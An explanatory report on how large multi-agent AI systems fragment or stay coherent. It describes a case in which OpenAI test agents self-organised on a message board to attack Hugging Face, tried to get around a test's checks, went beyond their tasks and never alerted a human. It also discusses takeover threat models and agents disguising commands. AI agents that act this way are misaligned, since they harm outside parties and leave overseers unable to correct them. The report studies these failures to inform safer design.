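Within a day, one agent had become a coordinator. It arrived about ten hours after another agent had started the board, and it had the same task but a much larger budget. The first agent gave it a file of notes so that it could take over the work. The new agent complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and began to assign tasks, eventually sending hundreds. Agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that originated with the coordinator.

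The coordinator sent about 20% of all assignments on its first day and about 5% two days later, when other agents had become more active, so there was no single chain of command. Agents other than the coordinator led the attack on Hugging Face and divided the work among specialists. When the attack began to look promising, hundreds of agents left other projects to join it. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% took part.

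The agents addressed about 25,000 messages to particular recipients, enough to connect at most 3% or 4% of the roughly 720,000 possible pairs. But they could all read the board, so an agent could learn about a project without contacting the agents working on it. The number of connected pairs is therefore a poor measure of how well a system can share information.

Agents also developed rules for using things they shared. An agent could be the "owner" of a file, tell others to "hold" or "stop", or veto a plan. In one case, a file disappeared while its owner was not responding. Another agent looked up how the group had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, waited for objections and then restored the file. When the owner returned, it thanked the other agent and left it in charge.

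But the rules often failed. One agent invited vetoes of a risky plan but waited only about 40 seconds before going ahead. Another ordered a hold on shared work, then found that somebody had changed it anyway. A third accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an action nobody wanted. Some agents then began to sign important messages, but at least one acted on a signature without checking it. These coordination failures did not stop the larger projects.

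Unlike the o3 agents in Yadav and colleagues' experiments, the agents on the message board were very willing to help one another. They usually shared what they found, and the investigators noticed no free-riding. Some agents even ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, occasionally after others pressured them. An OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate, which might explain this behavior.

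### A shared mistake and a missing report

Much of this effort was pointless, because of a shared error rather than fragmentation. Within hours, the agents had worked out answers that would have earned full marks. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI had not included such a check. The founder passed the false belief to its successor along with its notes, and hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways around the imagined check.

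The agents corrected some other mistakes. When their computers restarted unexpectedly, one agent thought it had found a pattern and told others to prepare for the next restart. The prediction failed, and others quickly rejected the theory. This mistake was easy to expose because the agents could watch the clock. They could not check their beliefs about the scorer in the same way, because they could not see it work before they submitted their answers, and each agent stopped running once it had submitted.

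The agents kept track of their limits, unlike those Xu and colleagues observed in office tasks. Their instructions specified how to solve each task, and they discussed this restriction at length while trying to get around it. Many also recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One agent asked the board whether it could email an outsider for access to data, and complied when another vetoed the idea on ethical grounds. But ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did, and one agent justified continuing partly because its peers were doing the same.

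No agent alerted a human. A search of about 1,300 records found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some of these agents decided that reporting was not their task or saw no easy way to do it, while others raised their concerns on the message board instead. Srinivasan and colleagues found similar behaviour among coders that noticed a problem but did not act on it. In this case, though, the agents' organisation gave them a message board where they could raise doubts, and the other agents on it had the same reasons to continue.

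People had an earlier chance to intervene. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board. They decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI paused several evaluations in early July after a related outage, then approved a restart on 7 July, the day before agents set up the board they used in the attack.

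The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it. They warn that these agents made mistakes and may have exaggerated how well the agents being studied worked together. They also could not tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. The agents did some things together that they probably could not have done alone, but they never found the general method they wanted for passing the test. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators suspect an outside cause, so nobody knows how long the organisation would otherwise have lasted.

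### What held these systems together

| | Navier–Stokes run | Browser project | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared goal | One problem, in several versions | One browser | Separate tasks, with a common interest in passing the test |
| Check on the result | Computer-checked proof | Compiler, web standards and screenshots | No feedback on scores before submission |
| Structure | Separate groups | Tree of planners and workers | Public board with several coordinators |
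| Human part | Chose the problem, moved agents and passed ideas between groups | Changed the design and instructions between runs | Set separate tasks and did not intend any cooperation |

In each of these cases, hundreds or thousands of agents kept working towards a recognisable goal for days, which suggests that systems above a modest size don't inevitably fragment. The cases also suggest that large systems don't need people to keep them coherent, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no human manager and Cursor's ran for a week without one.

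Fragmentation still occurred in all or most of these systems. Cursor's agents broke one another's code, and the agents on the message board duplicated work and overrode one another's orders. These failures did limited damage to the systems' own goals because agents could usually repair the code or try again. The online shop could do neither after its cost-cutter deleted the only copy of the old software. A system with little room for error might fail at a rate of inconsistency that Cursor found acceptable.

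Whether agents agree on something true seems to depend most on whether they have a reliable way to check it. The compiler could expose code that did not fit together, and Lean could expose a gap in a proof. The agents on the message board were well organised but had no such test of their belief about the scorer, and they spread the mistake as efficiently as they spread useful discoveries.

The three cases don't show how fragmentation changes with size, because nobody ran the same task with the same model and structure at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents. They are also a biased sample, because a company whose thousands of agents produced nothing useful would have little reason to announce it. OpenAI tried every open Millennium problem and announced a solution to one of them, though it had moved agents away from the others before they could finish. Cursor published its failed designs, but only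 alongside one it considered a success.

The Hugging Face incident became known because it caused harm, which creates a similar bias. Researchers at OpenAI told the investigators that the models involved had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. A board where agents disagreed or stopped posting would have attracted much less attention than one that led to an attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents in the July test never joined the main board. Researchers would need records of ordinary and abandoned runs, as well as the well-known ones, to estimate how often large systems fragment.

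## Could loss of coherence cause a catastrophe, or make one less likely?

Fragmentation has done only limited damage in the largest agent systems so far, but it could do much more in a system that runs a power station or a hospital, where some mistakes cannot be undone. It might also prevent harm, since a system whose parts work against each other may be unable to carry out a long plan to seize power.

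### Accidents without a broken part

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have serious accidents, however carefully people run them. A system is complex if its parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. It is tightly coupled if a disturbance in one part quickly reaches others, leaving little time to stop it. A nuclear power station is both, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, because a problem in one department can usually wait a few days. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare.

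Perrow also argued that complex systems need people on the spot who are free to respond to surprises, while tightly coupled systems need central control to make everyone's responses fit together, and that it is hard for an organisation to have both. Cursor faced a mild version of this dilemma when hundreds of its agents had to wait for the one that combined their work.

The theory is difficult to test because it has no agreed measure of complexity or coupling and does not predict how often accidents should happen. Safety engineers have also replied that people can prevent whole classes of accidents without foreseeing each one, by simplifying a system, loosening the links between its parts or removing the hazard.

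A set of engineering slides, *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*, distinguishes accidents caused by component failures from accidents caused by interactions among components. NASA probably lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999 through such an interaction. The touchdown sensors on the lander's legs gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew this, but the written requirements for the flight software did not mention it. The software probably treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines before the lander reached the surface. Each component behaved as its designers expected, so more reliable components would not have helped.

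Nancy Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* uses systems theory to explain accidents. In this model, an accident happens when the limits that keep a system safe are not adequately enforced, and the weakness can lie in an organisation as well as in a machine. The online shop's failed release fits this model. The shop had decided to keep the old version until Monday, but nothing made the cost-cutter observe that limit.

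### The Uber test car

On 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly predicted her path.

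The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of that type of object, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. But whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. It assigned no goal to objects classified as "other" and treated them as standing still.

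| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
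| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Most of these predictions were reasonable given how the software had labelled the object. A full series of positions would have shown it moving steadily across the road, but the software discarded the series each time the label changed. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres away. By a rough calculation, it could have stopped in about 42 metres within Uber's braking limits. When the software placed the woman fully in the car's path, about 22 metres remained.

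The car then needed emergency braking, but no part of the system provided it. Uber had programmed the software to wait one second before responding to an emergency, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake hard for no reason. The human operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the software didn't warn her when it began. She had spent most of the previous five seconds looking down towards where she had put her phone. When the second ended, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its limits. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually.

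Volvo, which built the car, had fitted it with an emergency braking system. That system switched off whenever Uber's was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other and partly because the brakes had no rule for which system took priority if both sent commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 simulations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Switching it off prevented a possible conflict between the two systems, but also removed a safeguard that would probably have saved her life.

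Fragmentation was only part of the problem in this case. The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, which was a failure within a single component. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road, and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. But the system also discarded the woman's earlier positions, which it had collected and needed, and that was a failure of integration.

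### The Amazon Web Services outage

The second case involved conventional automation, not AI, at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other organisations. It shows how programs that follow their own rules can disable a much larger system.

Computers find an online service by looking up its address in the domain name system (DNS). In October 2025, AWS's system for updating these addresses failed for DynamoDB, a database on which many of its other services depend. One program, the Planner, regularly wrote plans that set which machines should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, worked independently to put the plans into effect. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes what went wrong:

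1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner kept writing newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The delayed Enactor, whose check was now out of date, replaced the newer plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor deleted plans that were much older than its own, including the old plan that had just come into use.

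This removed every address for DynamoDB's main entry point in the region. It also left the system in an inconsistent state that stopped all the Enactors from applying further plans, so engineers had to repair it by hand. Like the shop's cost-cutter, the clean-up deleted something that met its rule for disposal while another process still needed it. AWS had set up three independent Enactors to make the system more resilient, but this also allowed two of them to conflict.

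DynamoDB recovered in less than three hours, but the wider disruption lasted more than 14. While DynamoDB was down, the system that manages AWS's physical servers gradually lost its connections to them. When DynamoDB returned, the system began to re-establish these connections, but there were so many that attempts expired before they could finish, which created more attempts. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted some of the managing computers.

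The recovery then caused further problems. A backlog left new servers without working network connections, and an automatic health check tested some of them too early. The health check repeatedly removed healthy equipment from service and put it back, until engineers turned off automatic removal. AWS's customer support site had a fallback in case an account system stopped responding, but the account system instead returned invalid responses that locked out legitimate users. The outage also affected other companies. heise's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that the messaging app Signal was down for hours.

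Neither case was a catastrophe in the sense of mass death or lasting loss of human control. One person died in Tempe, and the AWS outage was disruptive but temporary.

### Four routes to greater harm

If several parts of an AI system each have authority to act, they could take incompatible actions. Suppose a nuclear power station can run its cooling system on grid power or backup generators. One agent takes the generators out of service for maintenance because the grid supply is steady. Another disconnects the grid for repairs because its records list the generators as available. Either action would be safe alone, but together they cut off both of the cooling system's main power sources.

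This can cause a serious accident only if both agents can act without approval and do so before the records are up to date. There must also be no device that prevents both supplies from being off at once, and the emergency batteries must run out before staff restore power. Operators can prevent the accident by preventing any one of these conditions. The risk increases if they remove the protections to let agents work faster.

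When a safety duty is assigned to no part of a system, the harm may be visible only when the parts work together, as it was for the coders whose finished program sent sepsis patients home. A developer can find such a problem by testing the whole system, if someone is assigned to do it and the test resembles real use. Once the system is running, the time people have to respond matters most. The Uber operator had about a second to act after the software detected an emergency, whereas a hospital might notice a slow rise in deaths and switch the program off. To be catastrophic, the harm would have to be hard to detect, or already vast and irreversible when people first noticed it.

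**One part may cause harm that the other parts cannot stop.** A part may continue its task after the task has become harmful, like the health check at AWS that kept removing working equipment. This requires that the part have its own permissions and resources, and that the other parts cannot override it. At AWS, people could still switch the process off. A catastrophe would require a process that spread faster than people could respond, or one that they could not stop without causing serious harm. For example, if a country's electricity supply depended on a system of agents, shutting the system down might cause the blackout that its operators wanted to prevent.

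A failure can spread to linked systems when many services depend on the same part and have little spare capacity. It lasts longer if the tools for repairing it depend on that part too. AWS's engineers, for example, had to restore some of their internal tools before they could make further progress with the repair. For a failure of this kind to kill very large numbers of people, services such as power, water and food distribution would have to stop over a wide area for longer than people could manage without them.

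These routes can combine. The AWS outage began with conflicting actions, continued because the processes involved could not correct themselves, and spread through shared dependencies. It stayed limited because engineers could intervene and the failure was centred on one region.

### Where the evidence for catastrophe stops

No documented accident has followed any of these routes as far as a catastrophe, so the claim that they could lead to one rests on argument. Bales (2025) presents one such argument in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these will make one another much worse, and together they could destroy humanity's long-term potential.

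Accidents are one of these harms, and Bales suggests that AI could increase them in two ways. Companies might use AI because it is cheaper than people, even if it makes more mistakes. Or AI might make fewer mistakes but cause larger accidents, because it supports connected systems in which one failure can make the whole system fail. Fragmentation could contribute in either case.

Bales assumes that no single actor will dominate the world, that people will be able to keep up with the pace of change, and that no AI agent will pursue an unlimited goal. On these assumptions, a catastrophe does not require a united AI that wants power. But Bales aims only to show that the scenario is plausible enough to study, and deliberately focuses on how things might go wrong. The argument also depends on other harms, such as AI-assisted weapons and disinformation, so it does not show that accidents from fragmentation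 would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Past accidents give some reason to expect the damage to be limited, because people investigate them and change the system. AWS, for example, switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault. But this depended on engineers who understood the system and could take control of it. A company that left both the daily work and the repairs to agents might gradually lose that understanding and control.

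### The argument that disunity protects people

A system trying to seize power would probably need to acquire resources, hide its intentions and prevent people from shutting it down, perhaps over many months. Conflict among its parts could ruin the plan at any stage. If a plan had 30 essential steps and each succeeded 90% of the time, the plan would succeed only about 4% of the time. Failed attempts could also warn people of the danger.

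Hägele and colleagues therefore expect failures that look more like industrial accidents. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power station but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. This would be terrible, but the AI would not resist the people repairing the damage.

Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect such failures. A language model does not naturally pursue a fixed goal, so training has to make it do so. They point out that systems that consistently pursue one goal are vanishingly rare among all possible systems of this general type. They add that random errors tend to build up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them, and that many real-world actions cannot be undone.

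*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* replies that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare among all possible systems as coherent ones, yet training reliably produces them. Developers are also working hard to produce models that can complete long and difficult tasks. This is a convincing response to the argument from rarity, because training is a directed search rather than a random draw, but it does not settle whether models will correct their errors fast enough to carry out very long plans. The length of tasks that models can complete has grown rapidly, which suggests that correction has been improving, at least where a model can check its work.

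Even if the argument from disunity is right, it does not cover every harmful goal. Hägele and colleagues divide consistent error into two parts:

bias = failure to learn the training objective + difference between that objective and what people intended

Hägele and colleagues expect models to behave more consistently and learn their objectives more accurately as they improve. Most of the remaining error would then come from badly chosen objectives. For example, a hospital system trained to shorten waiting times might learn to turn away patients who need long treatment. Better training towards the same objective would only make it do this more reliably. Hägele and colleagues therefore recommend putting relatively more effort into choosing training objectives well.

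### Replies to the argument

Critics reply that a system can be both incoherent and dangerous. People have conflicting desires and often undermine their own plans, but they have still transformed the planet and driven other species to extinction. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* distinguishes how close a system comes to its best possible coordination from how much it can coordinate in total. Google, for example, may waste more of its potential now than when it had ten employees, but it can do far more.

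Losing coherence need not make an AI system safer if its ability grows faster than its coherence declines. Suppose a system's effective power were its ability multiplied by its coherence. A system with ten times the ability and half the coherence of another would then be five times as powerful. This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured either quantity in a way that would allow this calculation.

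The 30-step calculation also leaves out repeated attempts. With a 4% chance of success each time, 100 independent attempts would give about a 99% chance of at least one success. Real attempts would not be fully independent, and people might stop the system after an early failure. The protection therefore depends on how often failures happen, how visible they are, and how people respond.

If the first AI otherwise capable of taking over were too divided to do so, other developers would still build their own, and one of these might be more unified. Commercial pressure would favour this, because customers want agents that can finish long jobs. Disunity might then only delay a takeover, though the delay would be valuable if people used it to make later systems safer.

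A takeover would also not require every part of a large system to cooperate, because a fragmented system can still contain a group that works together well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be working separately, and those that joined in were a small minority of the agents in OpenAI's test. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had disguised some of their commands as others in about 7% of the records examined, though only on a small scale. Agents in a divided system may therefore be able to hide some of what they do.

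This incident is strong evidence that separate agents can organise themselves, but weaker evidence that they could take over. The agents were trying to pass a test, worked together for only a few days and spent much of that time on a check that did not exist. To seize power, they would probably have to keep to a hidden aim for much longer while people tried to stop them.

The experiments on inconsistent errors give reason to expect that some failures will be erratic, but they did not test whether a group of more capable agents could pursue a harmful goal despite those errors. Disunity probably offers some protection against takeover by systems that are barely capable of it, but less as their abilities improve. It offers no protection against an accident that needs no plan, such as the loss of cooling at the power station.

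Nor do failed attempts protect anyone if people carry on despite the warning, as OpenAI did before the attack on Hugging Face.

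## What keeps a large system coherent?

Developers can keep a system coherent only if they can tell when it is fragmenting, which is hard when every part seems to be working. They can measure how closely the agents' behaviour fits together, or trace a failed task back to its cause.

### Testing whether a group acts as one

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tested whether groups of language models act as a collective or as separate agents sharing a task. In the main experiment, ten agents each proposed a whole number, and the total had to match a hidden target. The agents did not see one another's guesses or know the size of the group. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten agents respond to "too low" by adding 5, the total rises by 50 and may overshoot. If they all then subtract 5, the total returns to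 its earlier value. The group does better if some agents make large changes while others hold steady, but nobody assigns these roles.

The test looks for synergy, which is information that several agents' behaviour provides jointly but not separately. If two people each toss a coin, neither result alone reveals whether the coins match, but the two together do. For each pair of agents, Riedl took the information that their current guesses give about their next ones and divided it into four parts:

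joint information = unique to A + unique to B + shared by both + synergy

Another measure covers the whole group:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

V is the group's error, the gap between its total and the target. Xₖ is agent k's guess, and t is the round. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. S is positive when the group's error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate contributions do. S can miss synergy because, when several agents share the same information, it subtracts that information more than once. Riedl also measured how well the guesses of any three agents predicted the group's next error, and compared all the results with shuffled data.

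Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The first gave only the rules, the second added a persona with a job and a personality, and the third also told agents to think about what the others might do. Synergy appeared with all three prompts. The agents' guesses reliably predicted the group's next error only with the third prompt, which suggests that those agents were working towards the same target. They also took on more distinct roles.

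However, the three prompts did not lead to significantly different success rates. Neither synergy nor shared information predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better. Riedl concludes that members of an effective group need to share a goal and contribute to it in different ways. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) uses the experiment as an example of how to check whether a team is more than the sum of its parts.

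The method is not yet a practical alarm, because the evidence comes from pooling hundreds of groups and a developer could not use it to judge one team after one night's work. Only about 3.5% of the groups passed the whole-group test individually at the 5% significance level, no more than chance would produce. A high synergy score would also not prove that agents were cooperating. The retailer's stock agent and cash agent responded to each other's every move, so they might score well while obstructing each other.

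### Finding the step that went wrong

After a failure, developers can read the system's log to find out which agent caused it and when. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. They collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent a total of about 84 hours labelling the failures and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

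The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the errors. It was best at naming the responsible agent when it read the whole log at once, and was right 53.5% of the time. It was best at finding the exact step when it read one step at a time, but was right only 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, it almost never found the right step.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, trained a small model to find the step that caused a run to fail. They created training examples by replaying failed runs with one step corrected and by inserting errors into successful runs. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, had a model turn each run's log into a map of which later steps reused earlier results. The model then worked backwards through the map, checking it against the log.

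The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the 184 failures when the model did not have the right answer to the original task. People designed one of the systems by hand, and software generated the others for particular tasks.

| Method | Agent, generated systems | Step, generated systems | Agent, hand-built system | Step, hand-built system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole log | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
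| AgenTracer | 63.7 | 37.3 | 63.8 | 20.7 |
| Claude Opus 5, whole log | 67.2 | 46.4 | 50.0 | 22.4 |
| Claude Opus 5, influence map | 71.2 | 55.2 | 63.8 | 29.3 |

Much of the improvement in finding the step came from better models, and the map added to it. But only 58 of the failures come from the hand-built system, so the map's advantage there is just four more correctly identified steps. *ASCon* (2026) reports 81.6% accuracy in identifying the agent and 63.9% in identifying the step, but on a different set of failures.

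For some failures, there may be no single correct answer about which step was at fault. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. It attributes much of the low accuracy in earlier studies to tests that accept only one answer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes "diffuse causation", where many individually reasonable actions combine to cause harm and no single step is decisive. For failures that no single correction would fully prevent, *DCFA* (2026) looks for the step whose correction would reduce the failure most.

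In the online shop's release, the answer depends on what counts as failure. If the manager had passed on the tester's warning, the deployer could have waited for more servers and the checkout would have kept running. If the manager had instead told the cost-cutter to keep the old version until Monday, the checkout would have stopped briefly and then recovered. The second omission is decisive only if the shop can tolerate a brief interruption.

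### Giving agents different information

Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, argues that AI systems can get reliable results from unreliable members as human institutions do, by separating duties and controlling who sees what. Waites built a system of seven agents that writes documents, three of which do the drafting and checking:

- The Composer writes a draft from a set of sources.
- The Corroborator compares every claim in the draft with the sources, and sends the draft back if any claim lacks support.
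- The Critic sees the draft and the assignment but not the sources. It scores the draft from 0 to 100, and usually sends it back if the score is below 85.

The Critic works without the sources because a reviewer who knows the evidence may not notice when the draft fails to explain it. The software gives the Critic no function for retrieving sources, so this limit does not depend on the Critic following an instruction.

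Waites ran 474 small writing tasks, and the system completed 69% of them. The Corroborator issued 733 verdicts and found at least one unsupported claim in 52% of cases. In 98 tasks with full review cycles, the Critic's score rose by an average of 25 points between the first draft and the last. Tasks took an average of 4.3 rounds.

In one task, the Composer had to write a literature review from a search transcript that contained only titles, authors and snippets. It first invented themes, and the Corroborator rejected the draft. Next it pointed out the problem and asked for clarification, but produced nothing to review. It then submitted a plain bibliography, which was accurate but scored 28. In the fourth round it refused to invent a synthesis and offered four alternatives, and this response scored 85. Nobody had told it to refuse, but the material it had access to about institutional design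 may have influenced it.

These results are promising but do not show that separating the information caused the improvement. Waites did not compare the system with a single agent, or with agents that were only told not to consult the sources. All the agents ran on Claude 4.5 models, a person supervised the work, and the test cost $149. The system's own Critic measured the improvement, and the Composer revised its drafts to satisfy that Critic. The nearly even split between accepted and rejected drafts does not establish genuine quality control, as Waites suggests it does, because a checker choosing at random between the two would also reject about half.

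### What each design choice costs

An agent can reliably follow only the limits it knows about, so the most direct protection is to pass every relevant limit down with each subtask. Reid and colleagues recommend doing this through a form with required fields instead of free-form notes. In their example, a contractor asks a chatbot for a flight to Sydney. The chatbot's note to a booking agent leaves out the departure airport, so the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. With a form, the empty field would have made the booking agent stop and ask for the airport.

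Those questions take time, and a form can record only what its designer thought to include. If the shop's test report had room only for "passed" or "failed", the tester could not have recorded its warning about the first hour. Reid and colleagues also recommend narrowing an agent's permissions each time work is delegated and checking them again before each sensitive action, which slows those actions.

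An agent with authority over the final result can reconcile conflicting reports, and central checking helped contain errors in Kim and colleagues' experiments. But the other agents may have to wait for it, as Cursor's did, and its mistakes affect all of them. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) found that failures in two hand-built systems clustered in the early steps, when a central agent planned the work and assigned it. Central authority can also narrow the range of ideas. OpenAI had groups of agents try to prove opposite answers to the Navier–Stokes problem. A single planner might have committed too early to the wrong one.

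Checks work best when the checker is unlikely to share the worker's mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a test of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Averaging repeated answers from one model has a similar weakness. To reduce shared mistakes, developers can use different models, give them different evidence, or hide each agent's answer until the others have replied.

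Using different models does not always stop an error from spreading. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts in AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies work together. A Claude model looked for the list and created an empty file with a matching name, which other agents took as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, even though people repeatedly told them it was not real. A record of who had created the file, and from what evidence, might have exposed the mistake.

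A check also has to cover the whole result, because reviewing subtasks separately did not restore ethical limits in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams. Repeated checking slows the work, as Waites's 4.3 rounds show, and a strict checker may reject an unusual idea before anyone has gathered evidence for it. If people do the checking, they limit the speed of the whole system. Reid and colleagues suggest capping each reviewer's workload and pausing low-priority agents when reviewers reach the cap.

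Using fewer agents reduces the work of coordination. In Riedl's preliminary tests on groups of 3 to 15 agents, each additional agent cut the odds of success by about 8%. At that rate, a group of 15 would have little more than a third of the odds of a group of three. Those agents could not talk to one another, so the figure may not apply to teams that can. Developers can also loosen the coupling between agents by giving them separate files, or by delaying actions so that someone can cancel them. But a smaller group can explore fewer approaches, agents with separate files may duplicate work or miss one another's discoveries, and a delay postpones useful actions as well as harmful ones.

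### Which measures would have saved the release?

The shop already had all the information it needed and a manager with authority over the release, so giving the manager more authority would not have helped. The table shows what would probably have happened if the shop had added one measure and changed nothing else.

| Added measure | Would the checkout have stopped? | Could the shop have restored the old version? |
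|---|---|---|
| A second tester | Yes | No |
| Separate review of each instruction | Yes | No |
| Tester's warning passed to the deployer | No | No, but it would still have been running |
| Shop's condition about Monday passed to the cost-cutter | Yes | Yes |
| Check of the whole plan against the shop's request and the test report | No | Yes |
| No deletions during a release | No | Yes |
| Deleted items kept recoverable for a week | Yes, briefly | Yes |

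Checking the whole plan would have prevented both problems only if the checker had connected the tester's warning to the deletions. A ban on deletions would have worked even if no agent understood the conflict. It would have cost the shop a few days of server rental, which is worth paying to avoid a deletion it could not undo. The same ban would cost much more in a system that releases software every hour.

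### What nobody has tested at scale

None of this evidence shows which measures would keep hundreds or thousands of agents coherent. Riedl's largest groups had 15 agents, and Waites's system had seven. The longest logs in the original failure-tracing tests had 130 steps, a tiny fraction of the record left by the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Riedl's method examines every pair and every set of three agents. Ten agents form 120 sets of three, but 1,000 form about 166 million, so a developer would have to examine only a sample.

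Cursor's much larger system used several of these measures at once, so its results cannot show how much each one contributed.

Testing a whole system is difficult, according to Reid and colleagues, because the number of possible situations grows rapidly with the number of agents, the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, and agents adapt to one another. They recommend starting with a few agents in an isolated environment and gradually adding more. Testers should also introduce faults on purpose, such as two contradictory results or a missing agent, and check whether the system keeps them from spreading.

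To learn which measures work at scale, researchers would have to change one measure at a time in teams of different sizes. Waites proposes similar comparisons for the document-writing system and estimates they would take about two person-years of work, plus substantial computing costs.

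## Is this a separate category of risk?

If fragmentation is only a form of unreliability or misalignment, developers can look for it with the tests they already run on each model. If it is a separate risk, a system could pass all those tests while nobody was responsible for how its parts fit together. A failure belongs in a separate category if it passes three tests:

- Cause: the fault does not lie in any single part.
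- Detection: tests of single parts miss the failure.
- Remedy: the fix works on the whole, and improving the parts one at a time is not enough.

*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) includes the tests of cause and detection in its definition of "emergent systemic risk". It defines this as a property of a group of models that arises from their interactions, can't be observed by evaluating the models individually, and makes the system less safe, reliable or accountable. The remedy test matters in practice because a new category of risk adds little if existing mitigations already work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, similarly groups risks by the kind of mitigation they need.

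In a small experiment reported in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on US driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Although each model followed the rule it had learned, together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

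Retraining either model to follow the other's rule would solve the problem, but nobody could tell by examining one model alone that it needed retraining. The remedy test should therefore be whether someone has to look at the whole system to choose the remedy, even if they then apply it to only one part.

### The four kinds of failure

| Kind of failure | Cause outside any single part? | Missed by tests of single parts? | Remedy needs a view of the whole? |
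|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting goals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Information never combined | Only if no part had all of it | Only if no part had all of it | Usually |
| Limits lost in delegation | Partly | Often | Yes |
| Variation between runs | No | No | No |

The retailer's stock agent and cash agent pass all three tests. Keeping products in stock and keeping cash free are both sensible goals. A developer who tested the stock agent alone would see it keep the shelves full. The conflict ends only when somebody decides how much cash the retailer should tie up in stock.

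Whether a failure to combine information is the fault of one part or of the whole system depends largely on whether any one part had all the information. In the online shop's release, the manager had both the tester's warning and the condition about Monday. A more careful manager would have prevented the omission, and a test that gave the manager the same reports and checked its next instructions could have exposed it. The failure was therefore largely the manager's. In the games console example, one agent placed orders and another raised prices, and neither saw the other's plan. Making each agent better at its own job would not have helped, so the fault lay in how the system was arranged.

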